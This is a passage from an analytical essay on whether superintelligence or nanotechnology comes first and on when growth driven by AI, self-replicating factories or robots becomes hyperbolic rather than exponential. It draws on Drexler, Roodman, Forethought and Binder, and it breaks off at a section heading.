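These measures show that AI could get this far without nanotechnology. They don't show that superintelligence is near, since a system could do very well on the first two and still be poor at choosing experiments or running a laboratory. But anyone who still expects nanotechnology to come first has to explain why AI would now stop advancing, or why atomically precise construction would suddenly catch up.

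### How AI could help to build nanotechnology

AI could help nanotechnology catch up. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has removed the protein-design obstacle that held up his 1981 plan for forty years. He cites RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a 2024 program that models proteins together with other kinds of molecule. This is useful because a protein machine would need to hold and position such molecules.

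Drexler expects design to be the bottleneck again in the later stages and AI to determine how fast they proceed. He says the chain of developments "remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He now calls AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary", because he thinks AI-driven advances in robotics, production and research would have broadly similar effects on what people can achieve, even without nanotechnology.

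AI can also make simulations faster. Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of atoms. A neural network trained on many such calculations can estimate the forces thousands of times faster. In *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, Levine and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 million calculations for training these networks, which took about six billion processor-hours. Faster estimates could help with Jones's worry that the surfaces of tiny machine parts will rearrange themselves, because a designer could test thousands of shapes before trying to make one. But the network is reliable only for arrangements similar to those in its training data, which may not include anything like a strained diamond gear.

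AI has already controlled the instruments in a few experiments. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning* (2020), Leinen and colleagues had a program learn by trial and error to peel single molecules off a silver surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. In *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Chen and colleagues used a similar method to move silver atoms into chosen positions. Both programs had to handle unpredictable changes in the tip. Neither assembled a structure by forming strong chemical bonds, as mechanosynthesis does, but the same approach might automate the slow work of lining up a tool, making contact and checking the image.

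Nanotechnology might also come before superintelligence but depend on earlier AI. AI well short of superintelligence might help engineers finish a nanofactory, and computers built by the factory might then help AI become superintelligent.

### Why experiments might set the pace

The LessWrong post *For FAI* criticizes stories about AI and nanotechnology for using phrases such as "cracks protein folding", because the physics gets "swept under the rug".

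Yudkowsky's one-week scenario is the easiest of these to compare with events. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most proteins accurately in 2020, and six years later nobody has built the nanosystem he described. Much remains to be done even after the folding problem is mostly solved. Protein designers still have to make their candidates and test them, and many fail. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was writing about a superintelligence that could design proteins to work together in a complicated chemical system, which is much harder than predicting their shapes.

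Automated laboratories can speed up making and testing, but they can also get the results wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that AI-guided robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The products of mechanosynthesis are also hard to verify, because researchers have to infer them from microscope images.

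Drexler and the sceptics disagree largely about how much of the work is design. Instantaneous design would make a project five times as fast if design took 80% of the time, but only 1.25 times as fast if it took 20%. A very capable AI could also reduce the number of experiments by choosing better ones, so the second figure is probably too low. But a factory that depends on several generations of new devices needs at least one working device from each generation before work on the next can start.

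### A 2026 estimate for brain emulation

In the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder estimated the order of arrival in detail for one of the four links. He or she asked when emulation might arrive relative to superintelligence, and whether emulation would make the arrival of superintelligence safer. Most of the data came from Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report, and djbinder combined them in rough calculations, many made with the AI model Claude.

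The memo's answer to the first question depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. For a world without AGI, djbinder largely accepts Schons's estimate that a human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest. But djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulation would come after AGI.

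If AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would still take about a year, because several stages have to happen one after another:

| Stage | Estimated time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Every correction takes weeks or months |
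| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic total and more than twelve as a realistic one. Even the optimistic figure assumes about $10 billion of equipment and success at the first attempt.

The first stage is the least certain, because it includes finding the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Sleep, hormones and common drugs affect these changes, which suggests that small errors in the rules would alter a person's character. The memo warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane".

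The answer to the second question is mostly no, because of cost. Nvidia's H100, an older chip than the B200, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of them just to store the state of its synapses. Renting 20,000 at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, and AI would have to cost less than that to replace one.

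If nanocomputers made computing 10,000 times cheaper, the price of an emulation would fall from $40,000 to $4. But ordinary AI would become cheaper by the same factor, so emulations would still cost more than AI, though less than human wages.

The memo is weaker on using nanotechnology to scan brains. It mentions nanobots only in passing and gives reasons to doubt that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better method than slicing and imaging. One reason is that a scan would have to get petabytes of information out of a living brain. That isn't much of a barrier, because by the memo's own figures the wiring amounts to about 1.7×10¹⁶ bits, which a single optical link carrying 100 billion bits per second could transmit in two days. The main difficulty is building trillions of devices that can collect the information and pass it to the link.

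### What could put nanotechnology first

The most obvious possibility is a halt to AI. The memo treats a global moratorium as the best case for emulation, and estimates what would be gained by developing it slightly sooner. Suppose that the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing in any month, that emulation would take T months, and that extra funding now would save Δ months. The saving makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses in the short interval between the earlier date and the later one. The chance of that is about

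hΔe^(−hT).

This chance is highest when h = 1/T, that is, when the moratorium lasts, on average, as long as emulation takes. The chance is then Δ/(eT). The memo estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, so the chance is at most about 0.9%. It gives only a 1% chance that both emulations would be useful for safety and countries would agree to a moratorium. The memo describes these numbers as guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to make the investment look good.

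The twelve-month figure depends on AGI already existing and helping with the work. Without AGI, emulation would follow something like Schons's schedule, so a halt before AGI would have to last decades. The same is probably true of nanofactories. A long halt would also be hard to maintain as nanotechnology progressed, because cheap nanocomputers would let small groups train powerful AI systems in secret.

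Some people have considered speeding up emulation instead of slowing AI down. In 2023 the Foresight Institute held a workshop, chaired by Sandberg, on whether faster work on emulation or brain-computer interfaces could reduce the danger from AI whose goals conflict with ours. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation worldwide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so the field has plenty of room to grow, but new laboratories take years to build.

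AI progress might also stall on its own. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, argues that if larger AI systems stop being worth their cost, AGI may have to wait for new ideas, possibly from the human brain. Better scanning would then help AI. But neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The memo lists twenty major innovations in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience on only two, the more recent from 1989. Researchers looking for a principle of learning might also find it by studying mouse brains, without human scans or nanorobots.

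A halt to progress in chips would favour nanotechnology more directly. If conventional chips stopped improving before AI reached superintelligence, and better programs couldn't make up the difference, atomically precise computers might be the only way to continue, which would make nanotechnology a bottleneck. For this to happen, the shortfall in computing power would have to be small enough for nanocomputers to close but too large to close with a few more years of building data centres.

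### What would still matter after superintelligence

If superintelligence comes first, scanning and implants will no longer be needed to create it, but people may still want them. An emulation could preserve a particular person. The memo deliberately leaves aside what emulations might contribute in the longer term. Nanorobots that repaired old brains would be valuable to the people treated even if machines did all the research. Connecting a person's brain to a superintelligence might help them follow what the machine was doing, though they might contribute very little to the work.

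If superintelligence came first, nanotechnology would still affect intelligence, but only through denser computers. A superintelligence running on ordinary chips would be limited by electricity and heat. If Drexler's calculations are right, the computers he describes would let it do about 10,000 times as much computing with the same power supply.

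## What separates hyperbolic growth from fast exponential growth

Growth is hyperbolic only if the growing quantity keeps raising its own growth rate. Drexler's nanocomputers might bring a 10,000-fold improvement, but on its own that would be a one-off gain, because it wouldn't make the next improvement arrive any sooner.

### The growth equation

One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε)

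Here x is whatever is growing, such as computing power or the economy, c is a constant, and ε is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, c·x^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is just c, and the doubling time stays at about 0.69/c however large x becomes. If ε is positive, every doubling of x multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, and the solution is

x(t) = x₀(1 − ε·g₀·t)^(−1/ε)

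where x₀ is the starting amount and g₀ the starting growth rate. The bracket shrinks to zero, and x goes to infinity, at

t* = 1/(ε·g₀).

Suppose x is initially growing at about 3.5% a year, which would double it in 20 years if the rate stayed constant, and ε is 0.5. Then t* is 1/(0.5 × 0.0347), or about 58 years. The first doubling takes 17 years instead of 20 because the growth rate is rising. The second takes 12 years and the third takes 8.5. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 58 years. After ten doublings, x is about a thousand times its original size and less than two years remain before t*.

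Exponential growth can still be much faster for nearly all of that time. A quantity that started at the same size and doubled every year, with no feedback, would stay ahead of the hyperbolic one until about four seconds before the end. Hyperbolic growth can look unremarkable for decades, and the evidence for it would be a doubling time that keeps shrinking, rather than one that is merely short.

A one-off gain also has a larger effect when growth is hyperbolic. If ε is zero and the doubling time is 20 years, a 10,000-fold jump in x saves about 266 years, and growth then continues at the old rate. If ε is 0.5, the same jump multiplies the growth rate by 100 and cuts the remaining 58 years to about seven months. Everything x stands for would have to jump, though, and better computers alone wouldn't make the whole economy 10,000 times larger.

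### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast, in which each doubling took half as long as the one before, is the case where ε = 1. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had already worked out a version that included the cost of computers in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this progress was due to computer scientists. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

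In his model, money buys artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more of them. Let N be the size of the whole research community, starting at 1, let p be the computing power a dollar buys, and let b be the yearly budget:

dN/dt = b·p

d(ln p)/dt = 0.173·N

The number 0.173 gives the four-year halving time when N is 1. If the budget would buy a tenth of a human-sized community each year at the starting price, N becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 21 years, and with ten times as much it takes between four and five. Close to the end, N grows in proportion to its own square, so its feedback exponent is 1. The exponent for computing power per dollar is 0.5, but both quantities become infinite at the same time.

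Solomonoff expected the hardware for ten thousand human-level machines to cost $100 million by about 2025, and he counted his 11 years from then. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in the research community over those years, not infinite growth.

No real quantity reaches infinity, because some limit that the formula leaves out will stop the growth first. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives several possible limits. The equations assume that every improvement spreads instantly, which may be close enough to true in an economy that grows 1% a year but not in one that grows 1% an hour. They also usually ignore the limited supply of energy and materials. When Roodman simulated an economy that used up its natural resources as it grew, output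 shot upward and then collapsed to zero. Something must therefore interrupt the growth by t*, but the formula doesn't identify what.

### Three conditions for hyperbolic growth

Whether ε is positive depends on how hard it is to improve technology and on which inputs can be copied. Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances. The growth rate of A is R^λ/A^β, so each doubling of R can support λ/β doublings of A before growth slows. That ratio is r, the returns to research.

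**Fixed hardware.** If AI programs do all the research into better AI programs on a fixed stock of computers, programs that are twice as effective do the work of twice as many researchers. R is then proportional to A, and A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The feedback exponent is λ − β, which is positive only if r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is less than 1, the growth rate keeps falling. This assumes that λ and β stay constant and that the research needs only the programs' labour, so extra experiments can't require extra computers.

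**Everything can be copied.** The requirement for hyperbolic growth is much weaker if machines can also build more machines. Let K be capital, the stock of computers, robots, factories and power stations. If capital can do all the work and nothing it needs runs short, twice as much capital produces twice as much new capital. At a fixed level of technology this is exponential growth, like that of bacteria with unlimited food. If the level of technology, A, also rises with capital, so that A = K^r, capital grows at a rate proportional to K^(1+r). Any r above zero gives hyperbolic growth, provided that the economy keeps reinvesting the same share of its output and that research effort grows along with capital.

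If one input, such as land, can't be copied, doubling capital multiplies output by only 2^α, where α is below 1. Capital K then grows at a rate proportional to A·K^α, where A is the level of technology. If A = K^r, that rate is proportional to K^(r+α), so the feedback exponent is r + α − 1 and growth is hyperbolic only if r exceeds 1 − α. This assumes that α stays constant as the economy grows and that technology keeps pace with capital. If technology lags, the end date is later but the threshold is the same.

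### Estimates of r for the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow faster. Roodman reports their estimate of β for the whole economy as 3.1, which means each doubling of technology makes the next gain of the same percentage nearly nine times as hard. They took λ to be 1, so r is about one third. Roodman adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled workers' wages and got a β of 4.0, which lowers r to a quarter.

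Returns vary widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 0.2 for computer chips, which makes r about 5. An r of one third for the economy is therefore weak evidence about r for AI research. But it is the natural figure for asking whether the whole economy could grow hyperbolically, and the answer then depends heavily on α. The table uses an initial doubling time of 20 years and an r of one third.

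| Inputs that grow with output | α | Feedback exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital only | 0.3 | −0.37 | Growth slows unless something else keeps growing |
| Most inputs | 0.6 | −0.07 | Growth slows gradually |
| Slightly more of them | 0.7 | 0.03 | Hyperbolic, ending after about 870 years |
| Everything except natural resources | 0.9 | 0.23 | Hyperbolic, ending after about 120 years |
| Everything | 1 | 0.33 | Hyperbolic, ending after about 87 years |

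At α = 0.7 the economy just passes the test for hyperbolic growth, but each doubling takes only about 2% less time than the one before, and almost anything could interrupt the trend over a few centuries. When an economy passes by such a small margin, nobody could distinguish its growth from exponential growth in ordinary economic data.

The 0.9 comes from Roodman's illustrative exponents, which are 0.3 each for capital, population and people's skills, and 0.1 for natural resources. With those values, hyperbolic growth needs an r of only 0.1, so even his pessimistic figure of 0.25 is enough.

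But α may not stay constant. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones considered an economy that needs many different tasks, only some of which machines can do. If the tasks can't easily replace one another, machines make their own part of the work very cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on the rest. The essential tasks that are hard to improve then limit growth. A simple example has two equally important tasks, with machines doing an amount M of one and people doing an amount H of the other:

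output = 2/(1/M + 1/H)

If both amounts start at 1, so does output. Ten times more machine work raises output to 1.8, and a million times more raises it to just under 2. Doubling the machines adds a lot at first but almost nothing later, so α falls towards zero as capital accumulates. An economy could pass the test at today's mix of inputs and fail it after a few doublings. Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that hyperbolic growth was possible in some versions of their model, including ones where machines take over every task. Whether growth becomes hyperbolic may therefore depend heavily on the last few jobs that machines can't do.

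### Population before 1960

The best-known evidence for hyperbolic growth comes from population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the growth equation to two dozen estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. They got an exponent of about 1, with the population becoming infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not really believe this would happen, and used the equation to draw attention to how rapidly the population was growing. In October 2026, five weeks before that date, there were about 8.3 billion people, while the formula gives well over a trillion.

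Population did not fall behind the forecast until around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that checks the curve against newer data. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the end date. However, *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* dates the end of hyperbolic growth to the early 1970s. Both dates can be right, because the growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, but population was already ahead of the curve and took decades to fall behind it.

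In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. An invention costs no more to make when many people use it, so a larger population should produce more inventions and benefit from all of them. For most of history, better technology mainly produced more food and therefore more people, who then invented more. Kremer extended the population figures back a million years and estimated exponents between about 1.0 and 1.2.

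He also had some evidence independent of those figures. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By the time Europeans reached the other four, the larger regions generally had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This fits the idea that more people produce more technology, but the test is weak because there are only five regions, and they also differ in climate, crops and animals.

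### Is the economy on the same curve?

Roodman fitted a similar equation to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift the later course of growth. His preferred estimate of ε was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume.

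The simple formula for t* helps explain why the predicted date of 2047 is so early. Gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that growth rate an exponent of 0.55 puts t* at about 2069. A t* of 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate. Roodman's own checks found the same problem, with growth faster than his model predicted in the nineteenth century and slower since 1960.

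Hanson (2000) described the same history as a sequence of exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. The doubling time is roughly constant within each mode, but each new mode grows about a hundred times faster than the last. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman notes that Hanson's pattern would give the next mode a doubling time of days or weeks, and that another could follow soon after. If the modes kept coming, the total time would again be finite. In Hanson's data, each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over, which averages out to a feedback exponent of roughly 0.8. The disagreement is about how growth speeds up, because on Hanson's view an economy could double at a steady rate for a long time before a sudden jump. He had only two such jumps since the hunting era to generalise from.

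### How good are the ancient figures?

Most of these studies rely on the same ancient population figures, so their findings of acceleration depend largely on one source. Kremer and Roodman both took their figures for the period after 10,000 BCE from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had used Kremer's figures.

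McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They had almost no evidence for most countries before about 1500. They preferred their world total for the year 1 partly because it fit the smoothly rising curve they expected, so that total is a poor test of the curve's shape.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. When he fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero. He also gave this result little weight because he didn't trust the data.

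The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, partly because of a simple calculation. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But he accepted that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. An error large enough to undermine this evidence for acceleration before 1500 therefore can't be ruled out.

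Christiano also argued that a series of separate exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. He pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce much the same pattern. Roodman objected that much of Garfinkel's case was against an exponent of exactly 1, even though any positive exponent makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date.

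Roodman had tested his result by raising or lowering the ancient figures according to their uncertainty. The exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date between 2043 and 2050. The test offers limited reassurance because he moved all the figures in the same direction at once, which preserves most of the shape that McEvedy and Jones gave them. It is fairly certain that growth was very slow for most of the last 10,000 years and sped up enormously after 1500. That pattern is compatible with a positive exponent over the whole period but doesn't establish one.

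### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the previous ten millennia. He explains both facts by a change in how people respond to wealth. At first, more output led to more children, so population grew along with capital and technology. As countries became richer, people started having fewer children.

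In the table's terms, this moved the economy from about 0.9, where only natural resources are fixed, towards 0.3, where only capital grows with output. An r of one third is more than enough at 0.9 but far too low at 0.3. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same argument without numbers: if ideas get harder to find, growth can accelerate when more output leads to more people, but without that link even steady growth needs a growing population.

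Steady exponential growth is harder to explain than hyperbolic growth. It requires a feedback exponent of exactly zero, or some input that independently grows at a constant rate. Population is the usual candidate, but Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown at a fairly steady average of 1.7% since 1820. Growth probably held steady partly because a rising share of people became researchers. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s. The share of researchers can't rise forever, so the steady growth of the last century may be temporary too.

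Machines that could do all the work people do would restore the old feedback, because factories can build more machines even when families choose to have fewer children. If only natural resources were then fixed, α would return to about 0.9. With an r of one third and today's growth rate, the end date would still be more than a century away. But t* is proportional to the starting doubling time, so the end date would be only about six years away if the factories and everything they depended on could double every year.

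## Self-replicating factories and growth in physical output

At Drexler's 10,000 seconds per doubling, one kilogram of nanofactories would become 10¹⁵ kilograms after 50 doublings, in a little under six days. That is roughly the mass of everything people have built and still use. The growth is only exponential, with a feedback exponent of zero, because every doubling takes the same time.

A faster replicator has a shorter doubling time, but growth is still exponential. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a doubling time of about an hour for Drexler's one-kilogram desktop design, provided that it can make all its own components, and 50 doublings would then take about two days. Growth is also exponential, but slower, if each replicator makes only a finite number of copies before it wears out or switches to other work, as Freitas and Merkle expected of real ones. If each one makes a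 copy in each of its first two periods and then stops, the working population grows 1.62-fold per period instead of doubling, and Drexler's kilogram needs about eight days instead of six.

Crowding slows growth more. In a solid mass of replicators, only those at the edge can reach fresh material, as noted in the mailing-list thread *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the volume grows with the cube of time, and each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. To keep the doubling time constant, the factories would have to bring in materials and send out new factories over ever longer distances.

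Growth becomes hyperbolic only if replicators also get better at replicating. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate. Machines that also did the research to improve themselves would speed up that increase, but machines that only did research might not cause it.

Better design could improve replicators considerably. J. Storrs Hall sketched a molecular mill that would have the mass of a million of the parts it makes and produce a billion parts per second. It would make its own mass in parts in a thousandth of a second, though this figure excludes assembling the parts into another mill and supplying raw materials and power. Hall was deliberately looking for an extreme. Machine parts can't get much smaller than a few atoms, so shrinking them can provide a very large gain in replication speed only once.

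### Forethought's industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate this feedback, though Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present it as a rough research note. It starts from a world in which AI can do people's thinking for them. At first, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. Better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce might together raise physical output about tenfold, a one-off gain. Robots then take over the physical work, in sets of factories that together make more robots and more factories. In the final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build almost anything, because small objects are quicker to make than large ones.

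Forethought uses two rough methods to estimate that the robot stock would first double in about a year. The first starts from US manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth, though much better management by AI might shorten that. The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker, would do $240,000 of work a year and cover its cost in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, which raises the estimate to about a year. One line in the appendix says "a few years" instead, so the exact figure is unreliable. The world's stock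 of robots most recently took six years to double.

The feedback comes from experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total number made so far. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast, so the growth rate doubles. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that halving the cost takes about three doublings of production in the whole economy and a fifth of a doubling for computer chips. Some chemical industries needed ten doublings. Forethought settles on one to five for robots.

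These numbers can be used directly in the growth equation. If the growth rate doubles after k doublings of the stock, ε is 1/k, and the equation gives an infinite stock after 1/(ε × 0.69) years if the initial doubling time is one year.

| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | ε | End date | Growth needed for six-week doublings | Growth needed for one-day doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
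| 1 | 1 | 1.4 years | 9-fold | 365-fold |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4.3 years | 660-fold | 49 million-fold |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.2 years | 50,000-fold | 6.5 trillion-fold |

With any of these exponents, growth is very rapid within a decade. The exponent affects how much room the economy needs to reach the fastest doublings, and the economy may well run out of room first.

Experience curves are a weak basis for predicting how far costs would fall. They come from industries that took years or decades to multiply their output, while engineers also did research that had little to do with the number of units sold. If some of the savings came from that research, or from the passage of time, multiplying production a thousandfold in a few years would lower costs by less than the curve predicts.

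### Flies, rats and sunlight

Davidson and Hadshar base their maximum replication speed on animals with brains, since a replicator that can rebuild an economy must be able to do complicated things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This agrees with a rule in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that replication time in biology rises with the fourth root of body mass. A rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a fly, so it should take about 23 times as long, which is about six weeks if flies take two days. Extending the rule down to a bacterium gives 16 minutes, close to the 20 minutes that *E. coli* takes.

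However, flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made. A fly population with plenty of fruit doubles in days, but the orchard doesn't double with it. An economy also has to reproduce its power supply, so the animals show how fast machines could copy themselves with an outside supply of energy.

Available energy also limits how far the stock of robots can grow. Forethought supposes that each humanoid robot uses 100 watts, like a human body, and that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powers them. That 5% is about 10¹⁶ watts, enough for 10¹⁴ robots. People had made fewer than 100,000 by 2025, so the stock could grow a billionfold. At an ε of 1/3, the doubling time would fall to one day after 49 million-fold growth, well before that limit.

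But this result depends on what we count as the starting stock. The number of humanoid robots could grow a billionfold because there are hardly any now, but the power stations, mines and steelworks that would have to grow alongside them don't have that much room to grow. Humanity already uses about 2×10¹³ watts, so 10¹⁶ watts is only 500 times more, or nine doublings. The table shows how fast the stock would be doubling when it reached the sunlight limit, if it started by doubling every year.

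| Starting stock | Room to grow | ε = 1 | ε = 1/3 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 humanoid robots | billionfold | under a second | 9 hours | 6 days |
| 100 million humanoid robots | millionfold | half a minute | 4 days | 23 days |
| All present energy use | 500-fold | 18 hours | 46 days | 105 days |

The times in seconds are absurd, and growth would hit the animal ceiling long before reaching them. The bottom row seems the best guide, since the whole industrial system has to reproduce itself, not just the robots. Forethought concedes something similar in a caveat, saying that any kind of capital with a less favourable experience curve could hold back the rest. With the middle exponent, an economy on the bottom row would speed up until it doubled about as fast as Forethought's rats, then run out of sunlight. It could use more than 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but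 using all of it would add only four or five doublings.

### Growth with known methods

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder estimates that an economy could double roughly every year if robots did all the work and technology never improved. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the detailed calculations. It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking needs ore and electricity, for example, and machinery needs steel. With added data on how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out, a method due to the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which the whole system can grow when it reinvests everything. In the calculations, Binder replaced human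 workers with robots at $30,000 each and computers to control them.

With factories running day and night, he gets a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of about ten and a half months. More expensive mining and fuel, and the time it takes to install new equipment, lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. If people also consume a realistic part of the output, it becomes a little over two years. Making robots and computers ten times as expensive lengthens the original doubling time only to a year and a half, because they are a small part of what a growing economy has to build.

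Today's economy couldn't start at that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double and about half as long to double again. In a simpler model in the same part, the amount invested at the start matters surprisingly little. Investing 13% of national income in self-reproducing industry doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

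This growth is eventually exponential, not hyperbolic. The first few doublings get faster only because the economy is shifting towards the industries that grow fastest, though on a graph this might look like the early part of a hyperbolic curve. Once the shift is complete, the doubling time stays constant. The calculation assumes no research, so the result doesn't depend on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

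One objection is that some part of the system will lag behind. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chip factories could be the bottleneck because they are very complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small fraction of the capital required, so the economy could compensate for slow construction by starting more factories. The commenter doubted that money could compensate in such a complicated industry. This seems a fair worry, since tables of purchases don't record how hard it is to train a supplier or get a production line to work.

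A few jobs may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before workers ran short, because everyone else could move to that task. After that, growth would depend on automating the remaining work, which he expects people would know how to do by then. This forecast may be right, but it doesn't follow from the tables. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

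### Delays

Better technology would speed this economy up. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months from methods people already use or once used, such as cheaper machines that wear out sooner and older processes that needed more labour but less equipment. It also includes a small model relevant to whether growth could be hyperbolic.

Suppose that each unit of capital produces v units of new capital a year, but that new capital takes a time τ to build and install before it can produce anything. The growth rate λ then satisfies

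λ = v·e^(−λτ).

If the delay is short compared with the doubling time, λ is close to v, and doubling the productivity of machines doubles the growth rate, as Forethought assumes. Once the delay is as long as the doubling time, doubling productivity no longer doubles the growth rate. The table gives results for a delay of three months.

| Output per unit of capital per year (v) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
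|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 66 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 27 days |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 15 days |

A thousandfold improvement in the machines makes growth only about twenty times as fast. If v keeps rising with the size of the economy while the delay stays fixed, growth still accelerates, but the formula no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires the delay to keep shrinking as well.

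Small machines could help most with this. A commenter on the same part made a cruder estimate of how fast a machine shop could copy itself, and his largest gain came from making everything smaller. Most industrial processes run about N times as fast when the equipment is N times smaller, though ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He chose machines a fifth of the usual size, which cut his estimated doubling time to about five weeks. The tiny economy could build full-sized goods once it had grown enough. Nanofactories would shrink the equipment as far as possible. They would shorten the time it takes to make a machine, but not the time needed to ship ore across an ocean or get permission to mine it.

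### How fast a power supply can copy itself

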